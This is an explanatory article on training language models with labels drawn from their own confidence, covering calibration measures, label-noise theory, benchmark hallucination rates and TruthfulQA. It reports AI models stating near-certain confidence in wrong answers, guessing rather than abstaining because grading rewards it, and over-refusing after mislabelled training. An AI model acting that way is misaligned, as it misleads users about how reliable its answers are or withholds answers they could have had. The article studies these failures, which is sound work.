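# Confident errors and training labels drawn from a model's own uncertainty

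## How a model's uncertainty becomes a training label

A large language model is a program that continues text. To answer a question, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model that produce those probabilities. The first and longest stage uses ordinary text, much of it written by people. Later stages teach the model to answer questions and solve problems, and most of these need labels, which mark answers as right or wrong.

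Labels normally come from outside the model, either from an annotator who judges an answer or from a program that compares it with a reference answer. Both sources become scarcer as models improve, because experts are expensive and nobody can supply a reliable reference for the hardest questions. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) attributes the growing interest in training without references to this shortage.

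The model's own uncertainty substitutes for a reference answer. The training procedure treats an answer as true if the model gives it every time or with high probability, and as false if the model's answers vary or have low probability. A training label computed from the model's confidence or the agreement among its answers is a self-derived label. Researchers often say "pseudo-label", a term older than today's language models. He and colleagues trace the practice back to earlier classifiers, which were already being trained on their own high-confidence guesses in 2013.

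A model's uncertainty can be used in place of a label because measuring it requires no reference answer. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) define uncertainty as the spread of a model's predictions, which has no correct value to check against. They reserve "confidence" for the belief that an answer is correct, which can be checked against a reference, but note that much of the literature uses the two words interchangeably. In that looser usage, confidence is how strongly a model favours an answer, and uncertainty is its opposite. A confident error is then a wrong answer that the model strongly favours, and a label derived from the model's own uncertainty marks it as correct.

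### Four measures of confidence

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), a benchmark of medical consultation, tests 27 methods of estimating a model's confidence. Ten use token probabilities, thirteen compare several answers to the same question, and four rely on asking the model about its answer. Asking can mean two different things, so in practice there are four kinds of measure.

Token probability is the most direct measure of a model's uncertainty. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 therefore has a probability of 0.36. Because each additional token multiplies the product by a number below one, longer answers score lower merely for being long. A common correction is to use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, here the cube root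 of 0.36, or about 0.71. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) apply a correction of this sort in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, but concede that it has little theoretical justification.

The token score also depends on the text that precedes the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) scored the same answers from five open models on four question sets, varying only the preceding text. The mean score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers, which asked for a best guess and its probability. The answers' accuracy was the same in both cases. With a cutoff of 0.5, an answer with the mean score would count as false after the bare question and true after the original prompt.

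The ranking of the answers also changed, so moving the cutoff would not fix this. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Kim and Kang found an AUROC of 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt.

Agreement between samples can be measured without access to the model's probabilities. The experimenter asks the model the same question several times, with tokens sampled randomly, and counts how many answers match. Counting is enough when the answer is a number or a multiple-choice letter. Sentences are harder to compare because two answers can be worded differently but mean the same thing, which is the problem semantic entropy was designed to handle.

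The third measure, P(True), comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The model first answers a question. A new prompt then shows it the question and its own answer, and asks whether the proposed answer is true or false. The score is the probability that the model gives to "True". *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version that discards any probability on other words:

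P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

If the model puts 0.6 on "True" and 0.2 on "False", the score is 0.75.

P(True) is sensitive to the prompt. Kadavath and colleagues found that on short-answer tasks it separated right answers from wrong ones better when the prompt also listed five sampled answers to the same question. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was typically near 50%, which is a problem if labels are assigned with a 50% cutoff. They also found that models tend to rate their own answers as plausible, which makes self-evaluation harder than judging answers written by someone else.

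The last method, stated confidence, prompts the model for the probability, between 0 and 1, that the answer it just gave is correct. This takes little compute and works through any chat window, but in small models the result is close to useless as a label. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence scores more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right, so a rule based on those scores would mark nearly every answer as true.

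### Semantic entropy for ten sampled answers

Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in *Nature* a year later. Semantic entropy is the entropy of a model's sampled answers after grouping those with the same meaning. An invented example shows the three steps, using the question "What is the capital of Australia?"

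The first step is to sample. Farquhar and colleagues draw ten answers at temperature 1, a setting that leaves the model's token probabilities as they are, though they exclude the least likely tokens. Suppose the ten answers are these:

- "Canberra" three times, "It is Canberra" twice and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" once
- "Sydney" twice and "It is Sydney" once
- "Melbourne" once

The procedure then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers share a meaning if each entails the other in the context of the question, so "Canberra" and "It is Canberra" belong together. A second language model checks for entailment. The procedure compares each answer in turn with the first member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches. In this example, it produces groups of six, three and one.

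The third step is the entropy itself. Write p(c) for the share of answers in group c. Then

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where the sum runs over the groups and ln is the natural logarithm. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their contributions are 0.306, 0.361 and 0.230, for a total of about 0.90. Ten answers with one meaning would score 0, and ten answers with ten meanings would score ln 10, about 2.30. Applying the same formula to the six exact wordings, without grouping, gives about 1.70. Nearly half of that figure reflects doubt about phrasing.

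The discrete version of semantic entropy takes a group's share of the samples as its probability. The full version adds up the token probabilities of the answers in each group and rescales the sums so they total one. Farquhar and colleagues report that the two perform similarly. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of task and model, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping.

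Some of semantic entropy's errors come from how it is calculated. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The grouping step treated these as different meanings, so a correct answer was counted as uncertain. Small samples cause the opposite error. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) finds that discrete semantic entropy underestimates the true value. A meaning with probability 0.1, for example, is missing from ten samples about 35% of the time, which makes the model's uncertainty look lower than it is.

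More samples and better grouping would reduce both problems, but they wouldn't help when all ten answers are "Sydney", because the entropy is 0, just as it is when all ten are "Canberra". Farquhar and colleagues exclude such cases from their target, confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence* (2024), the University of Oxford's press statement for the paper, Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

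Liang and colleagues give a small demonstration with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The model's sampled answers to a mathematics question agreed on a wrong result, so semantic uncertainty was low. But its internal state lay near a direction associated with uncertainty, and so still held information about doubt that was missing from the sampled answers.

### From a score to a label

All four measures produce a number on a scale, but much of training needs yes-or-no labels. A threshold converts the number into a label, in a slightly different way depending on what the labels will train.

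A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) to predict some property, such as whether the answer is right. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) train probes to predict whether semantic entropy is high or low. This avoids sampling repeatedly when the model is in use, which takes five to ten times the computation. They split the scores into two groups at the threshold that keeps the scores in each group as close as possible to that group's average. The threshold depends only on the training questions' scores, not on accuracy, so the Australian question, at 0.90, could be labelled high or low depending on the other questions in the training set.

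A reward model is trained to score answers, and its scores are then used to train another model. It learns from answers marked good or bad, or from pairs with the better answer marked. A developer can use P(True) to mark the answers. Kadavath and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 to select answers that were more likely to be correct, and the same threshold can separate good examples from bad ones. For pairs, the developer can mark the answer with the higher confidence score as better.

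In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more probable. The simplest self-derived version is the majority-vote reward, which gives 1 to each sampled answer that matches the most frequent answer and 0 to the rest. In the Australian example, the six "Canberra" answers receive 1 and the other four receive 0. If "Sydney" had come up six times, the "Sydney" answers would have received 1 instead. He and colleagues also list rewards that have no threshold and are proportional to confidence, such as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. These rest on the same assumption. According to their analysis, all of these rewards reinforce the answers the model was already most likely to give, which helps only when confidence matches correctness.

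### Confidence set against truth

Whichever measure of uncertainty is used, an answer is either confident or uncertain, and either right or wrong, which makes four cells. The rule "confident means true, uncertain means false" correctly labels answers that are confident and right or uncertain and wrong, and mislabels the rest. The counts below are invented and cover 1,000 answers, 100 of them about common myths.

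| | All answers | Common myths | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 630 | 25 | 605 |
| Confident and wrong | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Uncertain and right | 120 | 5 | 115 |
| Uncertain and wrong | 180 | 10 | 170 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Labelled correctly | 81% | 35% | 86% |

The rule labels 630 + 180 = 810 of the 1,000 answers correctly, or 81%. Because 750 of the answers are right, a rule that marked every answer as true would score 75%. Measuring confidence therefore adds only six percentage points.

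Of the 190 wrong labels, 70 are false answers labeled "true", and training on them reinforces falsehoods. Training on the other 120, which are true answers labeled "false", discourages the model from giving correct answers and can lead to over-refusal, where it declines questions it could have answered.

People repeat myths in their writing, so a model trained on that text can learn the false answer as the likely one. The rule is right on 25 + 10 = 35 of the 100 answers about myths. A coin toss would be right on about 50, and marking every answer false would be right on 70. On the other 900 answers, the rule is right on 775, or 86%. The 100 myth answers include 60 of the 70 confident errors.

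This does not show up in overall performance figures. Treating "confident" and "uncertain" as a two-level score, with ties counted as half, gives an AUROC of 0.78 over all 1,000 answers, close to the figure that Farquhar and colleagues report for semantic entropy. The AUROC is 0.49 on the myths and 0.89 on everything else. An evaluator who saw only the overall figure would have no reason to suspect that the score carries no information about truth on one subject.

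If a developer discards the uncertain answers and trains only on the 700 confident ones, label accuracy rises to 90%, since 630 of those answers are right. But all 70 confident errors remain in the training data. A stricter threshold would help only if the model were less confident in the myths than in the true answers, and there is no particular reason to expect that for a widely repeated myth.

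Even good calibration does not guarantee correct labels. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A threshold at 50% marks all of those answers as true, so one in five of the labels is wrong. Calibration is also an average over questions, so a model can be calibrated on the whole set and still be overconfident about the myths, as long as it is underconfident somewhere else.

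### Random and systematic label errors

The harm done by 190 wrong labels in 1,000 depends less on their number than on which examples are mislabeled. Statisticians have studied this problem, known as label noise, since well before language models.

Start with errors that fall at random. For some kind of answer, let p be the true probability that the answer is right, and suppose each label flips with probability e, whatever the question or answer. A label "true" can arise in two ways. The answer is right and its label survives, with probability p(1 − e), or the answer is wrong and its label flips, with probability (1 − p)e. Adding the two gives the probability that the learner sees "true":

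e + (1 − 2e)p

Subtracting one half from the expression gives (1 − 2e)(p − ½). If e is below one half, the first factor is positive, so the noise shrinks the margin but most labels are still "true" exactly when "true" is the more probable label. At e = ½ the labels carry no information, and above ½ the less probable label becomes the majority.

Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, trace this constant-rate model to Dana Angluin and Philip Laird in 1988 and describe more realistic models that followed. In class-conditional noise, labels on true items flip at one constant rate and labels on false items at another. In instance- and label-dependent noise, the rate also varies with the item, as when annotators mislabel blurred photographs more often than sharp ones. Self-derived labels belong in this last group because their error rate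 can differ between a question about a myth and one about arithmetic.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) proved in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* that the flip rate e can differ from item to item without changing the best classifier, provided it stays below one half everywhere and is the same for true and false items. But learning is slower. Their bound multiplies the learner's excess error by up to 1/(1 − 2e) at the highest flip rate, which is a factor of ten at e = 0.45.

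However, only the dividing line at one half stays the same. With e = 0.19, an answer that is right with probability 0.95 is labeled "true" with probability 0.78, and an answer that is certain to be right is labeled "true" with probability only 0.81. A probe that fits these labels perfectly would never report 90%, so a user who required 90% before trusting an answer would never trust one.

In the invented example, 19% of labels are wrong and 30% of the myth answers are right. If the wrong labels fell at random, a myth answer would be labelled "true" with probability 0.19 + 0.62 × 0.30, or about 0.38. That is below one half, so the learner would correctly lean towards "false". But the rule mislabels 5 of the 30 right myth answers and 60 of the 70 wrong ones. Because the flip rates differ between right and wrong answers, the general formula from Menon and colleagues is needed, and it gives (25/30)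 × 0.30 + (60/70) × 0.70 = 0.85. A learner that can recognise myth questions sees 85% of their answers labelled "true" when only 30% are true, and it learns to lean towards "true" when it should lean towards "false". This is systematic label error, meaning wrong labels that recur for a recognisable kind of question or answer, so that training can learn them as a rule.

When labeling errors run mostly in one direction, they can reverse the majority label even if fewer than half of the labels are flipped. Suppose 40% of answers of some kind are right. All the right answers are labeled "true", and so are 30% of the wrong ones. The learner then sees "true" on 58% of the answers (0.40 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.58), although most of them are wrong.

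More data of the same sort does not help, because it only measures the 85% more precisely. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) generalizes this result by measuring how much of the true signal survives in the noisy labels. For two classes, this is the noisy margin over one half divided by the true margin, or zero when the two margins favor different classes. Random noise at 19% leaves 0.62 of the signal, while none is left on the myths. If the signal is absent for a tenth of all questions, no learning method that sees only noisy labels can guarantee a worst-case excess error below 5 percentage points, however many labels it receives.

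The same theory explains why classifiers can often tolerate heavy label noise. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, classifiers trained on randomly flipped labels stayed close to the best possible accuracy until half the labels were wrong with two classes, or 90% with ten. Accuracy then dropped abruptly. Classifiers can tolerate human labeling errors nearly as well. On a set of small photographs where annotators had mislabeled 40%, a linear classifier still reached 95.7% accuracy. Zhu and colleagues estimated that the wrong label outweighed the right one on at most 4% of the images.

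That classifier used fixed features from another network. A large network trained end to end on noisy labels did worse because it fitted the noise. Most probes are also small classifiers on fixed activations, so random label errors should hurt them less than they hurt a model whose weights are all trained on those labels. This design does not protect them against systematic errors.

A construction by Im and Grigas shows why better algorithms cannot solve this problem. It has two worlds that differ on one kind of question. In one, two thirds of the answers are right, and the labels wrongly mark a quarter of the right ones as false. In the other, one third of the answers are right, and the labels wrongly mark a quarter of the wrong ones as true. Because half the labels are "true" in both worlds, a million more labels would not reveal which world the learner is in, though a few dozen reference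 answers probably would.

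## What calibration studies measure and what post-training changes

Labels derived from a model's confidence are useful only if that confidence tracks accuracy. Researchers usually plot this relationship in a reliability diagram. They sort the model's answers by confidence into bins, often ten, and plot each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence.

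Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its number of answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

The sum runs over the bins. Bin b holds n_b of the N answers, acc(b) is the share of them that are right, and conf(b) is their average confidence. Suppose a model's answers fall into two bins. The first holds 600 answers with an average confidence of 0.95, and 80% of them are right. The second holds 400 answers with an average confidence of 0.55, and 50% of them are right. The model's ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

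A model can have an ECE of zero even if its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. If it is right 75% of the time and assigns 75% confidence to every answer, its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.5. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so it does not show whether the scores are on the right scale. Dividing every score by ten leaves AUROC unchanged but puts every answer below a cutoff of 50%. A rule with a fixed cutoff therefore needs both a good ranking and scores on the right scale.

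### Calibration by kind of question

Each bin mixes answers on every subject, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. In the invented set of 1,000 answers, 90% of the confident answers and 40% of the uncertain ones were right. If the model reports those two figures as its confidence, its ECE is 0. But only 25 of its 85 confident answers about myths are right (29%), compared with 605 of 615 (98%) on everything else. The ECE is 0.53 for the myths alone and 0.06 for the rest. Compared with what 90% confidence predicts, the model got 51.5 fewer confident answers right on the myths and 51.5 more on the other questions.

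A model's calibration can vary widely between tasks. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) tested five open models on seven tasks. GLM-4, with 9 billion parameters, had an average ECE of 0.111, but its ECE was 0.016 when choosing the most plausible end to a passage and 0.315 when answering trivia questions from memory. Qwen3-4B's ECE was 0.069 on school mathematics problems and 0.255 on the same trivia.

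Each of those figures is an average over many subjects. To find a badly calibrated subject within the trivia, a researcher has to think of measuring it separately and needs reference answers for it, which self-derived labels were supposed to replace.

### Before and after post-training

A base model has gone through only the first stage of training, and the later stages are called post-training. Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) found that the model's answer probabilities matched its accuracy much less well after post-training than before.

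That comparison did not show whether the training itself was responsible or the chat format that comes with it, which uses special markers to assign each piece of text to the user or the assistant. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the two by testing six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, each as a base model, as a post-trained model without the chat format, and as a post-trained model with it. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

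Post-training accounted for most of the increase in calibration error. Average ECE, measured from the probabilities of the answer letters, rose from 0.062 to 0.193 with post-training and to 0.220 with the chat format added. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 percentage points and then another 1.1. The increase in ECE varied widely between models. It rose from 0.057 to 0.109 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but from 0.062 to 0.421 in the smallest Gemma.

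Asking the models about their confidence did not avoid the problem, as the averages over the six models show.

| Measure of confidence | ECE, base model | ECE, post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer letter | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Stated on a scale from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.50 |

For the last three measures, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each question's four options in turn. Three quarters of the answers they asked about were therefore wrong, so a model that approved of nearly everything would have a very large error. This makes the table a harsh test of stated confidence, which Katherine Tian and colleagues had earlier found to be better calibrated than token probabilities in post-trained models. But the test is relevant to labeling, where the purpose is to reject wrong answers.

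### Whose answer it is

Kadavath and colleagues noticed that models tend to find their own answers plausible. One explanation is that a model's answers are the kind of text it considers likely. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They placed the same answer either in the assistant's turn, where the model's own text normally goes, or in the user's turn, and then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct.

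The models were more confident in an answer when it was in the assistant's turn than when it was in the user's. The average difference was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for the verbal scale. Since only one of the four options can be right, confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, it added up to 135–243% for answers in the user's turn and 198–315% for answers in the assistant's.

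The pattern also appeared on questions without answer options, and in GPT-5.2, a closed model, where the difference ranged from 8 to 22 points. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the difference averaged 8 to 11 points. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues note that the pattern is the reverse of sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with the user.

For labels, the most damaging cases are wrong answers that scored close to 0 in the user's turn and as high as 60% in the assistant's. With a 50% cutoff, moving such an answer from the user's turn to the assistant's can change its label from "false" to "true". A developer who labels answers with P(True) should therefore present them as the user's, which requires no retraining. That brings the scores closer to the right scale, but it doesn't necessarily make them better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero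 and colleagues found no clear separation between the scores of right and wrong answers in general.

### Training by imitation and training by reward

Xie and colleagues attribute the loss of calibration to what each kind of training optimizes. Suppose, for example, that for some kind of question, answer A is correct 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time, and nothing in the question indicates which is correct. Let q be the probability the model assigns to A.

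Training on example text penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually follows. If the examples contain the correct answers, the average penalty is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

which is smallest at q = 0.7. Imitation therefore produces a calibrated model, at least when there is enough data and the model can fit it. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer maximizes the average reward instead:

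0.7q + 0.3(1 − q)

The expected reward is largest at q = 1. Always answering A earns 0.70 per question, while answering A 70% of the time earns only 0.58. The model with the highest reward is therefore certain of an answer that is wrong 30% of the time. In practice, the training algorithm limits the size of each update, so the model moves towards certainty without necessarily reaching it.

Training a model to imitate text calibrates it to the frequencies in that text. If 70% of the passages on some subject repeat a myth, the training loss is lowest when the model gives the myth a probability of 0.7.

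Xie and colleagues tested their account by training Qwen3-4B further on the same data in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers; GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning; and direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and increases the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. The figures are averages over the seven tasks.

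| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Xie and colleagues' averages only partly support their conclusion that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. ECE fell under both methods, a drop they attribute to the rise in accuracy, and only DPO lowered the AUROC. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment could not show what the first round did to a calibrated model. It does show that supervised fine-tuning can repair much of the damage to calibration.

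The repair requires reference answers. For the mathematics and trivia questions, Xie and colleagues had the model generate its own solutions and used the references to select the correct ones for training. A developer without references could not do this, and selecting solutions by the model's own confidence instead would bring back the original problem.

Xie and colleagues' trivia results also show that moving a labeling cutoff has little effect when a model's confidence collapses towards 0 or 1. They used a cutoff to decide when the model should look up documents before answering. In the starting model, 25% of answers fell below a cutoff of 0.1 and 31% below a cutoff of 0.9, so moving the cutoff between those values would change the decision for only 6% of answers. After supervised fine-tuning, 2% fell below 0.1 and 84% below 0.9.

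Using that same cutoff of 0.9 to assign labels would mark 69% of the starting model's trivia answers "true", although only 54% were right. Even if every right answer were above the cutoff, 15% of all the answers would be wrong but labeled "true", which is more than a fifth of the "true" labels.

### Stated confidence near 100%

The near-maximum stated confidence already noted in small models also appears in a widely used product. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited the language model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple provides to app developers on its devices. Its stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8%, with an ECE of 0.70. They note that an ECE this large results partly from confidence hardly varying, and they put more weight on the AUROC of 0.47, which is no better than guessing. Three other small models had AUROCs between 0.47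 and 0.52.

In 68% of its factual answers, the Apple model was wrong while stating a confidence of at least 80%. On 110 questions with a false premise, such as questions about things that do not exist, it gave a substantive answer with that level of confidence 69% of the time.

Pandey and colleagues also trained a classifier to separate confident right answers from confident wrong ones using 15 features that a user could see, including length and hedging. It did barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.55. Agreement among five answers to the same question was a much better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on school mathematics, compared with 0.53 and 0.52 for stated confidence on the same questions. The model evidently had some information about its likely errors that its stated confidence did not reflect. Apple's interface does not expose token probabilities, so the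 audit could not test whether those probabilities reflected this information.

In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), five models answered 10,000 reasoning problems and mostly reported confidence above 0.90, despite large differences in accuracy.

### How often leading models guess

For the strongest current models, a more widely available statistic is how often they answer when they do not know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" leaves out the questions that a model answers correctly. As Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it, the rate is

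incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 has a rate of 25%, because it gave wrong answers to 10 of the 40 questions it didn't get right. If it had guessed at the 30 it declined and got them all wrong, the rate would be 100%, although its accuracy would still be 60%.

Leading models varied widely in autumn 2026. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

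Some of this difference may come from reasoning effort, because the Google models ran at high effort and the others at maximum. Effort can change the rate a great deal, and Gemini 4 Carbon's was only 4% at medium effort. A low rate also doesn't show that a model knows a lot. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had one of the three lowest rates on the benchmark's results page, at 8%.

If a developer treats every attempted answer as true, what matters is the share of those answers that are wrong, which is different from the hallucination rate. This share can be calculated using the benchmark's net score, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. The figures marked "about" below are calculated from the published ones and leave out partial answers.

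| Model and effort setting | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | about 57% | about 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | about 65% | 50% | about 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 11% | about 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 4% | about 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 guessed on a larger share of the questions it could not answer than Claude Opus 5.5 did, but it could answer more questions, so a smaller share of its attempted answers were wrong. Among the four models, Gemini 4 Argon would produce the most accurate labels from its attempted answers, but it would leave about half of the questions unlabeled.

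The benchmark does not record how confident the models were in their wrong answers. It counts a wrong guess made at 30% confidence the same as a misconception held with high confidence, although a confidence threshold would filter out only the guess.

### Why grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces wrong answers to two stages. The first is training on text, which the paper shows leads to errors even if the text contains none. The proof compares writing an answer with the apparently easier task of judging whether an answer is valid. A model that could write only valid answers could also be used to judge them, so a model will write some invalid answers where valid and invalid ones are hard to tell apart. There are exceptions, such as a model that always replies "I don't know", but the training objective does not lead to such a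 model.

The second stage is evaluation. Most tests award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one or for "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so guessing pays however small p is. With a penalty of k points for each wrong answer, the average score for guessing becomes

p − k(1 − p)

which is positive only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). The AA-Omniscience net score has k = 1, so a guess pays only when it is more likely right than wrong. A penalty of 3 points would raise that threshold to 75%.

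Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to change their scoring, because adding separate hallucination tests would leave most of the incentive to guess in place. Artificial Analysis has moved a little in this direction. Version 5 of its Intelligence Index, a composite score for comparing models, gives a 5% weight to the hallucination rate and a 10% weight to accuracy on the same questions (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

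The remedy should not extend to every task. When it launched the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2025) agreed that grading without penalties encourages guessing, but noted that attempts that might fail are useful in other work, such as coding new features. A program that fails its tests does little harm, whereas a false date in an answer may go unnoticed.

Models can also guess less without becoming less accurate. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% on the older version of the questions, down from 92% for its predecessor, and was modestly more accurate. This fits the view that much guessing is learned in training, though the comparison does not show what OpenAI changed.

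The grading argument explains why a model answers, but not why it would be confident. A model that guesses whenever p is 0.3, and reports a confidence of 0.3, gets all the points available from guessing and is still perfectly calibrated. Labeling answers "false" when confidence is below 50% would be correct for 70% of those guesses. Confident errors need a further cause, such as training that pushes probabilities towards 1 or reward models that give higher scores to confident-sounding answers.

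### Measures that can still supply labels

Stated confidence is the weakest candidate after post-training, at least in small models, because it barely varies and ranks correct answers above wrong ones at a rate close to chance. Token probabilities and P(True) are more reliable, as long as the developer normalizes them. Post-trained models often begin a reply with a word such as "Sure", which takes probability away from the answer. Xie and colleagues corrected for this by counting only the probability on permitted answers, as in the earlier formula for P(True). This raised the average AUROC from 0.538 to 0.748 in the smallest Gemma but made no difference in GLM-4.

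With that correction, the five models in the study had average AUROCs between 0.749 and 0.810, so they still ranked answers reasonably well after post-training, even though they were no longer well calibrated. This is enough to choose the better of two answers more often than not, or to select a small set of answers for training, but it doesn't justify a cutoff at 50%. To choose a cutoff, a developer needs reference answers for a sample of questions, preferably from each subject the labels will cover.

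Agreement among samples is the best option when token probabilities are unavailable. Pandey and colleagues used it to make the Apple model abstain whenever its sampled answers disagreed, and accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 43% to 83%. Those answers would make much better labels than the model's unfiltered output, but about one in six would still be wrong.

Agreement between samples also becomes less informative as training pushes probabilities towards 1. In the example with answers A and B, a model that gives answer A with probability q = 0.7 gives it in all ten samples only 3% of the time. If reinforcement learning raises q to 0.98, all ten samples agree on A 82% of the time, but A is still correct for only 70% of the questions.

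## Common misconceptions learned from human text

A model trained to imitate text learns how often people write something, whether or not it is true. The standard test of the consequences is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions on subjects that people often get wrong. The paper calls a false answer an imitative falsehood if a model gives it because the training text makes that answer likely.

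Lin and colleagues contrast misconceptions learned from human text with errors caused by missing knowledge. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to multiply 1,241 by 123, it returned 14,812 instead of 152,643. No body of text repeats that wrong figure, so the model had just not learned to multiply, and a larger model or more training should help. GPT-3 also produced the claim that people who crack their knuckles a lot may develop arthritis. People make this claim in writing, so a model that imitates text more closely is more likely to repeat it. Lin and colleagues therefore expected larger models to do worse on such questions, a pattern they call inverse scaling.

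### How Lin and colleagues built the test

Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer falsely. They tested each one several times on the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, using random sampling, and dropped the questions it consistently got right, leaving 437. They then used that experience to write another 380 without testing them on the model. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law, conspiracies and proverbs. Each has a set of true and false reference answers and a source.

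Because GPT-3's failures decided which of the 437 questions stayed in, its score does not show how often it repeats misconceptions in general.

A claim counts as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" is false. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always said "No comment" would score 100% for truthfulness. Lin and colleagues judged the answers themselves, and to expose such evasion they also judged whether each one was informative.

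Two outsiders checked the work. One chose between a true and a false reference answer for each of 100 questions and disagreed with the answer key on 7% of them. The other answered 250 questions with internet access, at a suggested two minutes each, and those answers became the human baseline.

| | True | True and informative | False and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human participant | 94% | 87% | 6% |
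| Best model (GPT-3, 175 billion parameters) | 58% | 21% | 42% |

The model's prompt encouraged it to be truthful. Even so, nearly two thirds of its true answers were true only because they said little.

### Why larger models did worse

The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller, and larger GPT-2 and GPT-3 models were also generally less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only "You smash a mirror," while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck.

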